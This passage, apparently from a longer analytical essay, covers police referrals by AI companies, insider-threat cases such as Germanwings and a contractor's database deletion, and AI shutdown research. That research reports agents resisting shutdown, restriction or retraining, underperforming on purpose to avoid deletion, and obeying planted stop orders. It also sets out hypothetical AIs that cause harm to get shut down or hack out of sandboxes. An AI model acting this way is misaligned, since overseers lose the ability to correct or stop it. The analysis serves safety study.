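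In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The province sued him and the company in September. The lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled them, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without it, outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

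### Bans, police referrals and control of materials

An account ban helps only if the attacker can't regain access. At Tumbler Ridge the attacker had a second account, and a banned user can also turn to another company's model or an ordinary search engine. A ban may make things worse if the company stops seeing what the user writes and tells nobody what it has already seen.

A referral to the police can interrupt a plan, whatever the attacker wants, but only if the attacker has revealed enough to justify acting and the police have both time and something useful to do. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so there was time to act, but it is impossible to say whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The Secret Service study gives reason for caution: twelve of its attackers had previously lost a gun or a weapons permit, or been ordered to give up a weapon,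 and nine of them still used firearms in their attacks. Police had confiscated one man's guns twice, and someone had returned them both times. Another man gave his guns to a friend when he was ordered to surrender them.

Controlling materials denies attackers the means if they have no other source. In September 2016 a gun shop owner refused to sell to a 20-year-old because something about him seemed wrong, but hours later the 20-year-old killed five people with a relative's gun. Of the 133 attackers who used firearms, 38 were barred from having one under federal law. Checks on buyers may also miss purchases made by someone other than the attacker. Prosecutors say some of the material reached Palm Springs this way.

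Even so, denying someone the deadliest weapon may save lives. Of the 126 attacks with firearms, 105 killed at least one person, whereas fewer than half of the other attacks did. Part of that difference may be because people more determined to kill choose guns. But an attacker who doesn't care about surviving still has to use whatever weapon is available, and a knife usually kills fewer people than a rifle.

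### How widely AI companies should refer users to the police

Most people who show the warning signs never attack anyone, as the National Threat Assessment Center stresses. Screening a popular chatbot's users for these signs therefore produces many false alarms. Suppose 50 of a service's 500 million users are planning a mass attack. An automated filter flags 40 of them, along with one in every 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 people. Human reviewers then keep 30 of the 40 and dismiss 99% of the other 50,000. The police receive 530 names, of which 500 are false alarms.

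A stricter rule would reduce the number of referrals. If the company referred only users who named a target and a time, it might send 13 names, 3 of them real planners. The police could investigate all 13 closely, but they would never hear about 27 of the 30 planners whom reviewers had found. The Secret Service data suggest that this loss is realistic, because few of the attackers who had threatened their eventual targets said where or when they would attack. The study therefore advises communities not to wait for a specific threat, and OpenAI's new criteria reflect the same reasoning.

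The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A visit from a crisis worker may help a suicidal user who had no intention of hurting anyone, but an armed raid could be disastrous. The study lists crisis intervention, social services and mental health treatment as possible responses, along with criminal proceedings if the facts warrant them. Referral on weak evidence is much easier to defend where such services exist and the police use them.

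Malicious users could make the problem worse. The researcher Marc-André Argentino, whom Sherman quotes, says nihilistic networks use a strategy of flooding the authorities with incidents that take little effort to create, including hoax reports of shootings. Anyone who learned which phrases trigger a referral could waste police time by typing them. Zoschak and Keneally estimate that they lacked the information to assess between 100 and 500 school threats in 2025, so investigators already have many uncertain cases.

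The privacy objection would remain even if the filters were far more accurate. People write about violence in fiction, in research and when they are angry, and in the United States the Constitution protects the mere expression of extreme beliefs. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may confide in a chatbot because it seems private, and might stop if the company could tell the police. O'Leary presents referral as a balance between users' privacy and public safety, but the company decides how to weigh the two.

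One reply is that OpenAI scans conversations anyway, and its staff had already reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. Telling the police would have added to the intrusion without requiring the company to watch anyone new. This is a good argument for referring accounts that reviewers have banned over apparent preparations for violence, but a much weaker one for scanning more conversations or reporting every user who expresses hatred or despair. Publishing the number of referrals, and how many proved justified, would let outsiders check whether the threshold for referral was reasonable.

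Wider referral may also make attackers more careful. One attacker in the Secret Service study looked up whether Google searches are monitored and what gun shops must report. A person who expects to die still has good reason to hide evidence before an attack, even with little reason to hide it afterward.

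## Insiders with no future to protect

Pilots, laboratory scientists and database administrators can do great harm with the access their work already gives them. Employers cannot supervise such insiders every minute, so they rely heavily on what the insiders would lose by misbehaving, such as a salary, a professional licence or a good name. These threats are payoff-dependent, but strong for most staff. An employer can dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a court needs for a conviction, and a pilot who loses a licence cannot fly for another airline.

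Dismissal can remove most of what deters an employee from attacking. Consider an administrator who could delete her company's databases, and apply the earlier condition for attacking, qG > c + wrL. With G = 10, c = 1, r = 0.8, L = 20 and w = 1 as before, but q raised to 0.9 by her access, deleting the data is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her. That is less than 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 17, so she leaves it alone. Suppose that 15 of the 20 is her job and reputation, and 5 is the legal penalty. Once the company dismisses her, she has lost the 15 whatever she does next. The right side of the condition falls to 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, and she deletes the databases. If the company closes her account before telling her, q might fall to 0.05. The attack would then be worth only 0.5 to her, and she would have no reason to try.

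When an employee becomes suicidal, w falls, but they still have their job, licence and access. A former employer keeps some influence over someone who resigns, because that person may still need a reference, but it has much less over someone who is retiring.

### The Germanwings crash

On March 24, 2015, an Airbus A320 operated by Germanwings, a Lufthansa subsidiary, crashed in the French Alps on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded in its *Final Report* (2016) that the 27-year-old co-pilot had crashed the plane deliberately to kill himself.

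The captain left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone outside used the keypad to ask to be let in. Calls on the intercom and knocking followed, then violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers in Marseille called the plane eleven times and got no answer. The plane hit a mountain about ten minutes after the descent began.

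After the September 11 attacks, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. To enter the cockpit on this aircraft, a crew member typed a code that sounded a buzzer, and a pilot released the door. If the pilots had fainted, the crew could type an emergency code, which unlocked the door after 15 seconds unless somebody inside moved a switch to "lock". The switch also disabled the keypad for five minutes. This system can keep out a hijacker who has learned the codes, but it lets whoever is in the cockpit decide who enters. The investigators could not tell from the recording whether the co-pilot had used the switch.

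A locked cockpit door can also protect a plane from one of its own pilots. In 2012 a JetBlue captain began talking incoherently about religion during a flight from New York to Las Vegas, then left the cockpit. A flight attendant brought in an off-duty captain to help the first officer. When the disturbed captain tried to get back in with his code, passengers restrained him, and the plane landed safely in Texas.

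BEA considered doors that the crew could open from outside even if the pilot in the cockpit refused, for example with fingerprints or a key that a pilot takes when leaving. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken protection against hijackers or add cost for little or no gain in security. It also judged attacks from the cabin a greater threat than pilot suicide.

### Why the co-pilot hid his illness

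The co-pilot had severe depression in 2008 and 2009, during his training. Lufthansa's medical centre recertified him in July 2009, on condition that the certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he developed symptoms that most of the experts BEA consulted thought were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. The same doctor then signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash, but the co-pilot did not give Germanwings the sick note. He flew on 35 days between December and March, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported any concern.

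European rules depended on the pilot reporting his own illness to an aviation doctor, which could have ended his career. He had contributed €60,000 to the cost of his training and borrowed about €41,000 of it. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his employer's insurance would have made a single payment of about €59,000. He had no insurance for lost earnings, and in a December 2014 email he wrote that the condition on his medical certificate was making it hard to get.

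A rule meant to protect passengers from ill pilots therefore gave this pilot a reason to hide his illness. BEA considers it probable, but not proven, that he feared losing his licence. It also suggests that the illness had impaired his judgement, in which case he might not have reported it under any rules. A harsher penalty for concealment probably would not have helped. While he still hoped for a career, it would have added little to what he already stood to lose, and it would not have deterred him once he was planning to die.

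Reducing what employees lose by being honest is more promising. The French nuclear industry offers employees who become unfit for their work another post at the same salary. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States let some pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants under medical supervision. Germanwings pilots could also get confidential support from colleagues, but the investigators found no record that the co-pilot had used it.

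His doctors could have reported him, but under German law doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison. The law made an exception for imminent danger but did not clearly define the term. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report dangerously unfit pilots. Such a duty does not depend on pilots being honest with the authorities, but it may discourage them from seeing a doctor at all. BEA recommended clearer reporting rules and better protection against lost income, and warned that adopting only some of its proposals could be counterproductive.

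More testing would probably not have solved the problem either. Specialists told the investigators that nobody can predict the onset of sudden psychosis, and that patients can pretend to be well. Aviation medicine commonly accepts up to a 1% annual risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. For mental disorders that might lead a pilot to crash the plane, the BEA argues that the limit should be at least a hundred times lower, at 0.01% or less, but acknowledges that this may be hard to achieve.

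### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find another way to reduce the risk. A flight attendant would enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left. Lufthansa adopted the rule the same day, although its chief executive had just called it unnecessary, according to Fortune's *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015).

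A flight attendant in the cockpit can't fly the plane but can open the door. The BEA also thought another person's presence might interrupt the narrow, all-or-nothing thinking common in suicidal people. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone, which suggests that having someone with him made a difference.

Even so, the investigators did not endorse the rule, because a second person had not prevented some earlier crashes. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia pushed the controls forward just before landing while his co-pilot tried to pull the nose up, and 24 people died. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44. Fortune's *France Urges Tougher Pilot Checks After Germanwings Crash* (2016) reports that the agency also cited the loss of an EgyptAir flight in 1999, which killed 217. That example is weaker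 because the relief co-pilot was alone when the plane began its dive, though the captain got back in and could not save it. In 2013 a captain at the Mozambican airline LAM was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot was set to descend to the ground. Others knocked on the door during the descent, and 33 people died in the crash.

These cases prove that the rule cannot stop every suicidal pilot. Lists of crashes can't show how many it would stop, because they leave out any pilot who gives up the idea when a flight attendant walks in.

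Most respondents to an EASA survey in early 2016 opposed the recommendation. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the result, the agency also analysed a smaller group of 268, including airlines, national authorities and unions. Of these, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. EASA warned that the respondents might not be representative. That summer it left the decision to each airline.

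German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, objecting that the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" might help a hijacker (Courthouse News, 2017). According to The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017), their trade association had counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four other pilot suicides of this kind. The comparison is a poor guide to the rule's value because many of the hijackings took place before airlines strengthened their doors, and many ended with the passengers alive. BEA lists six crashes since 1980 alone that a crew member caused, or may have caused, deliberately, though one pilot had nobody else on board. The door also has to open whenever a pilot goes to the toilet, so the rule mainly adds the time it takes two people to change places.

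EASA changed its position again on May 18, 2026, when its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) returned to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times, chiefly because a pilot who is alone may fall ill. The agency found that experience did not support the fear that the practice creates greater risks than it removes, either in countries that require it, including the United States, China and Japan, or at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. The recommendation is not binding, and national authorities may accept other measures that an airline shows to be equally safe.

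### Warning signs among trusted staff

Insiders are also the main concern at nuclear sites. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also describe an insider who set off explosives on a reactor's steel pressure vessel. Many such saboteurs seem to have wanted to send management a message, not to release radioactivity. Such people still care about what happens afterwards, and a manager who deals with their complaint may remove the motive.

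Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from cases at nuclear and other high-security sites. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider threats arise only in other organisations, that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will recognise and report warning signs, or that insiders will never conspire. They also advise against relying on any single safeguard. They chose their cases to show how security fails, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

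In a 2015 article on the "critical path" to insider attacks, the psychologists Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers describe how such failures can build up. Drawing on earlier studies of spies and other harmful insiders, they describe people who start with a vulnerability, such as a psychiatric condition or a history of breaking rules. A personal, professional or financial crisis adds stress, and they begin to behave in worrying ways. Their employer then ignores the behaviour or makes matters worse, for instance by abruptly dismissing them without assessing the risk. Many people go through several of these stages and never harm anyone, so the model is more useful for deciding whom to help than for predicting who will attack.

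Bruce Ivins's case fits much of this path. The US Justice Department concluded that Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. A panel of behavioural experts reported the same year that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from such work, and that the Army could have discovered this history.

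If the government was right, the danger Ivins posed changed when he was about to lose everything. By its account, he attacked to save his career, because the anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for years was in trouble and an attack would revive interest in it. In 2008, with charges approaching, he told a therapy group that he planned to kill colleagues. A counsellor alerted the authorities, who had him admitted to hospital.

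### Sabotage after dismissal

Dismissal is a common trigger for computer sabotage. In 2005 the Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of 49 insider attacks on American organisations between 1996 and 2002. Former employees and contractors carried out 59% of the attacks, and about half of these former staff had been fired. Fewer than half of all the attackers still had authorised access at the time. The others used methods such as shared accounts or secret accounts they had created earlier. The study did not include dismissed staff who never attacked, so it cannot show how likely a dismissed employee is to attack.

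Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for Opexus, a company that hosted data for the US government. Both had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to hack government computers. Opexus told CyberScoop that its background checks covered the seven years before it hired them in 2023 and 2024 (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*). Their convictions were older than that, but an online search for their names would have revealed them. Their record came to light when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation vetted Sohaib for work on its data, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

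Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, but left their access in place. Prosecutors say Muneeb was in the company's network five minutes after the firing. The brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The security firm Mandiant had counted more than 30 in an earlier investigation. Some of the data was permanently lost.

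Both brothers still cared about their futures. They destroyed evidence and, when reporters contacted them, denied wrongdoing. The threat of prison did not stop them, even though each had already served a sentence. Their jobs had not kept them honest before that day either. On February 1, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave the password to Muneeb. Someone later used it to break into that person's email.

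Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On May 7, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. At the time, his sentencing was set for September 9, but the department's case page, updated in July, lists a hearing on December 16 and does not specify which brother it concerns.

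Revoking a person's permission to do a job does not remove their means of doing it. In October 1999, an Air Botswana pilot whose licence had been revoked for medical reasons got hold of an aircraft and deliberately crashed it at Gaborone airport. He was alone on board and was the only person killed.

### Four ways to restrain an insider

| Safeguard | What the insider has to want | Where it fails |
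|---|---|---|
| Personnel screening | Nothing, if other people's records reveal the risk. If it relies on self-reporting, the insider must value safety or treatment above the job. | The insider has a clean record, changes after being hired, or hides an illness. |
| Two-person authorisation | Nothing, if the second person can block the act. | The second person is an accomplice, is deceived, or cannot react in time. |
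| Removal of access at dismissal | Nothing. | The insider acts before the dismissal, or has another way in. |
| Confidential help | To recover, or to keep working. | The insider distrusts the promise of confidentiality, is too ill to ask, or does not want anyone to intervene. |

Confidential help is the only one of the four that always depends on the insider's cooperation, but it can also give someone a future worth protecting, which would make the threat of dismissal effective again. It conflicts with screening if supervisors can use what people say in confidence to end their careers. A partial solution is to suspend people from dangerous duties while they recover, without cutting their pay or treating the suspension as a punishment.

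In personnel reliability programmes, such as the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons, supervisors and medical staff keep assessing each person's fitness after hiring and can remove someone from duty. This can catch changes that a single background check would miss, but supervisors still have to notice them, and the Germanwings co-pilot's colleagues did not. The military also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, so safety does not depend entirely on judging people correctly.

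Removing access at dismissal takes little effort, but closing one account may not be enough. In an email to government staff after he was fired, Sohaib Akhter claimed that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for its databases. If that was true, the company would also have had to change the shared password. Requiring a second administrator to approve every deletion would have protected the data even while the brothers' accounts remained open, provided neither could approve the other's requests.

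## AI systems that accept or seek shutdown

A developer can most easily switch off an AI system that doesn't mind being shut down, because the system has no reason to interfere. But the threat of shutdown would not deter such a system.

### How often AI agents try to keep running

*SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person hands an AI agent a decision that affects the agent itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy must report faults in its own dose checks, knowing that the report will lead to its deactivation. The researchers counted anything an agent did to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason. They used a second AI model to judge the agent's behaviour and fixed rules to check the log of its actions.

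The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 trials, and in 70% of those cases the step their employer needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), while their rate of resistance to shutdown requests was near the middle of the range.

A simpler test gave much lower figures. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer work, then observed what each of seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. In 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time.

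Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate in the first study, disobeyed at most 1.1% of the time in any of these three sets of tasks. The situations were very different, because an order to stop leaves little to decide, whereas the pharmacy agent had to take a step that would end its own operation, with nobody pressing it to do so. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

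### A drive to survive or a job to finish

Agents may resist shutdown because they want to survive or because they want to finish a task. Much of the evidence fits the second explanation. Models that disobeyed an order to stop often said that the task came first or was nearly finished, though others doubted that the order was genuine. Biyani and colleagues found that, in all three sets of tasks, agents disobeyed least when the message said that the task itself had been cancelled, which left them nothing to finish.

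Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models partway through a list of maths problems received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which one would not expect from models with a strong drive to survive.

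The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rated the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It found that the two studies it considered could not distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler reactions to how the scenarios were set up.

Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Agents blocked the required step in 24% of trials when they faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction instead. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of trials to 3%, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. In a separate comparison, agents deliberately did badly on a short test in 24% of trials when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.

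Other comparisons involved factors unrelated to the agent's own survival. A coding agent resisted in 10% of trials when asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents were also at least as likely to protect an ordinary software tool from a cost cut as to protect themselves.

Both explanations therefore seem to be right some of the time, although the reason an agent gives may not be the real one. They also call for different remedies. Telling an agent that a colleague will finish its work may reassure it if it is worried about the task, but won't help if it is trying to avoid deletion.

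### Indifference, correction and wanting shutdown

Designers who want an AI to permit shutdown can aim for three kinds of system. An AI that is indifferent to shutdown will not give up anything to make it more or less likely. An AI can give its own survival no weight and still lack this indifference, as the earlier model of a shutdown button showed. A corrigible AI lets its overseers change it or switch it off. The third kind of AI has shutdown as a goal.

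*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible system to do more than passively accept shutdown. The system must also not deceive or manipulate its programmers, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must ensure that any new systems it builds can be corrected too.

| Design aim | If the shutdown button breaks | If overseers try to change its goal | If overseers threaten to switch it off |
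|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to shutdown | Leaves it broken if repairing it costs anything | May resist, unless it is also indifferent to that change | Ignores the threat |
| Acceptance of correction | Repairs it or reports the fault | Allows or helps with the change | Stops when told to, without any threat |
| Wanting shutdown | Repairs it in order to use it | May resist, because a new goal could keep it running | Welcomes the threat |

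Accepting correction also requires knowing whose orders to accept. In runs where agents couldn't check the signature on an order, Biyani and colleagues hid orders to stop in files the agents were reading, where a stranger might put them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed one. But Fable 5 also disobeyed 23% of genuine orders on one set of tasks in those runs, compared with none when it could check the signature.

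### The shutdown problem in numbers

Soares and colleagues asked how to build an agent that pursues a normal goal until someone presses a button, then shuts down, and never tries to influence whether anyone presses it. An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the reward's size is hard to get right.

Suppose that an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running, that the reward for shutting down is S, and that there is a 50% chance of a press. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

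0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × S.

By spending 1 unit of effort that it would otherwise put into its work, it can block the button and cut the chance of a press to 10%. It then expects

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × S.

Blocking is better if S is below 7.75. The agent could instead spend the same effort on getting someone to press the button, which raises the chance of a press to 90%. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × S, which is better than leaving the button alone if S is above 10.25. If S is between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the button alone.

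A more capable agent may find ways to interfere that lose it less. If it loses only 0.1 by interfering, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. An agent with S = 9 previously left the button alone, but now blocks it. As the loss approaches zero, only S = 10 is safe, as in Thornley's model, where the agent loses nothing by interfering. Even S = 10 stops being safe if the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and then has much more to gain by staying on.

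Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed adjusting the reward automatically. The adjustment, f, is

f = (value expected if nobody presses the button) − (value of shutting down if somebody does).

If running is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, f is 6, so the agent gets 10 either way. If the value of running rises to 20, f rises to 16. The agent has nothing to gain by influencing the button, and even a tiny loss of utility from trying would stop it.

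This solution has two serious flaws. First, the agent will not give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when it does. Second, it has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the value expected without a press is 10. The adjustment then gives it 10 on tails as well. Such an agent might take wild gambles and have itself switched off whenever it lost.

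Thorstad thinks this setup ignores what an agent learns from a request to stop. Suppose an agent values its work at 10, but when its overseers ask it to stop, it concludes that there is a 20% chance it is about to cause harm worth −100. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, so it prefers to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

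This works only if the agent cares about the harm and trusts its overseers to judge it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and learns that drugs are the most effective way. People who object can't persuade it to stop, because by its own standard the drugs are working. An AI that wanted destruction could likewise take a request to stop as a sign that it was succeeding.

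### An AI whose goal is to be switched off

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied how an idealised learning agent would treat its own death. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises one of their results, which is that an agent that knows its environment will try to shut down immediately if its rewards are always negative while it runs and zero after shutdown. At −1 an hour, for instance, running for another 100 hours would be worth −100, while shutting down would be worth 0. The result depends on how the designer sets the rewards. Adding 2 to every hourly reward would not change which task the agent prefers in a given hour, but the agent would then receive +1 for each hour it ran and would want to stay on.

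An agent that shuts down immediately is fairly safe but does no useful work. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) therefore proposes making shutdown hard to reach. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, but its designers lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access to it in exchange for completed tasks. An AI that can't hack does the tasks. If it develops the dangerous ability to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

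Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is a safer goal than most. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to count them again or make spares. An AI whose goal is to shut down can be sure it hasn't succeeded yet while it is still thinking, and once it has shut down it can't do anything more.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an AI that wants to be shut down, but cannot press the shutdown button itself, may do harm on purpose to make people press it. For example, an AI that makes pictures of cute animals might start producing disturbing ones, and a more powerful AI could do something far worse. Such an AI would resemble an attacker who wants the police to shoot him, except that overseers who shut it down would also be stopping the attack.

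Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers can shut down the misbehaving version, learn from it and build a better environment for the next one. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", in which overseers cut the AI's computing power until it can no longer cause trouble, but leave it barely running. Misbehaving would then be a worse way for the AI to get itself shut down than doing the work.

The slow shutdown is the better reply because it removes the AI's ability to act but doesn't fulfill its goal. But overseers must be able to cut its computing power before it does serious harm, and they must not simply switch it off. If they do so even once, other AI systems with the same goal may learn that causing harm gets them shut down. The promise to learn from mistakes is less reassuring, since the first mistake could kill people.

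An AI that seeks shutdown could also choose a dangerous way to achieve it. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure no copy was left running.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training an agent to seek shutdown could lead it to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. The agent might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

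### Shutdown as a safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, with useful work second. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and a simple shutdown button sits between them. To guard against an AI that gains unrestricted internet access, for example, designers could set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the AI visits it.

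Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI if four conditions hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. Developers then stop building stronger AI.

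Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a skill level of 70 and level 50 is enough to reach the button. An AI at level 60 would switch itself off, and its developers would stop there. But if they went straight from a model at level 45 to one at level 75, they would get no warning. The first condition is also hard to meet, because designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability. If an AI has to hack its way out of a sandbox to reach the button, one that is bad at hacking but very good at manipulating people may never reach it.

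The third condition could fail if the AI's training also taught it to complete every task. It might then put off shutdown until it had finished its secondary job, perhaps making large changes to the world to do so. The fourth condition depends on the developers, because a company whose new model keeps switching itself off has an obvious commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer worries about a race in which companies take ever larger risks.

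An escape route to shutdown could cause harm even if it works as intended. For example, patients might suffer if a hospital had relied on an AI for years and the AI then reached its shutdown button. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that an AI will find either immediately or never.

The valve is meant to protect developers from their own mistakes. Someone who wanted an AI to cause destruction could leave it out or train the AI to ignore it.

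### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley proposes a form of indifference that does not need a precisely adjusted reward. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather earn 5 than 3 in a two-hour run, but it has no preference between any two-hour run and any ten-hour run. Doubling the longer run's earnings would not change that, whereas in the earlier numerical example even a small improvement could lead the agent to block the shutdown button.

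Thorstad describes a test in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The test shows that such training can work, but these agents were far simpler than current AI models, and it may not work on a system that plans and uses language.

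Thorstad objects that the agents give up too much. An agent still picks the shorter run about half the time, even if a longer run would let it collect a thousand more coins. Thorstad compares its reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because keeping the money makes jail more likely.

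### What happens to the threat of shutdown

The comparison with the tax-dodger also suggests that a threat of shutdown won't deter an indifferent agent. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that stands to lose something if it is shut down has a reason to seek the power to prevent shutdown.
2. An AI that is indifferent to shutdown does not have that reason.
3. A threatened penalty deters only an actor that would lose something by it.
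4. An AI that is indifferent to shutdown loses nothing by it.

The first two imply that indifference removes a reason to seek power, and the last two that it makes the threat of shutdown useless.

The first premise is sound as long as it claims only that the AI has a reason, since other things it values may outweigh that reason. The second is true, but the AI may have other reasons to want power. An indifferent AI that runs a factory has no reason to guard its off switch, but it may still want more machines and raw materials because they would increase output however long it runs.

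The third premise follows from the earlier model, in which a penalty matters only through the loss, L. The premise covers only threats of shutdown, so the AI may still respond to a threat against something else it values.

Whether the fourth is true depends on the kind of indifference. An AI that gives its own survival no weight can still lose an unfinished task if it is shut down. With Armstrong's adjustment or Thornley's preferences, even that loss does not affect its choice. Suppose the factory AI can make 10 units today within the legal pollution limit, or 12 by breaking it. Tomorrow, if it is still running, it will make another 10 either way. The chance that inspectors will switch it off tonight is 10% if it obeys the limit and 90% if it does not.

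An ordinary AI that wants to maximise output obeys the pollution limit, because it expects 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 units if it obeys and 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 13 if it does not. An AI with Thornley's preferences compares runs of equal length. It breaks the limit because doing so gives 12 units instead of 10 if the run ends tonight, and 22 instead of 20 if it continues tomorrow. An AI with Armstrong's adjustment also breaks the limit, because it acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button. An AI that wants shutdown has an extra reason to pollute, because the inspectors threaten to shut it down if it does.

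The argument therefore succeeds against full indifference, but it does not apply in the same way to an AI that accepts correction, which may obey the pollution limit because its overseers told it to.

Losing the threat of shutdown matters less than it may seem because, as the earlier sections explained, the threat is weak against an AI that has finished its task or is sure of winning. An AI that fears shutdown enough to behave well also has a reason to resist it. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, agents blocked the required step twice as often when they faced deletion as when they faced restriction. If overseers can reliably switch an AI off in time, they gain more from reduced resistance than they lose by giving up the threat. If they can't, they lose a deterrent and have little to replace it.

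### When switching it off comes too late

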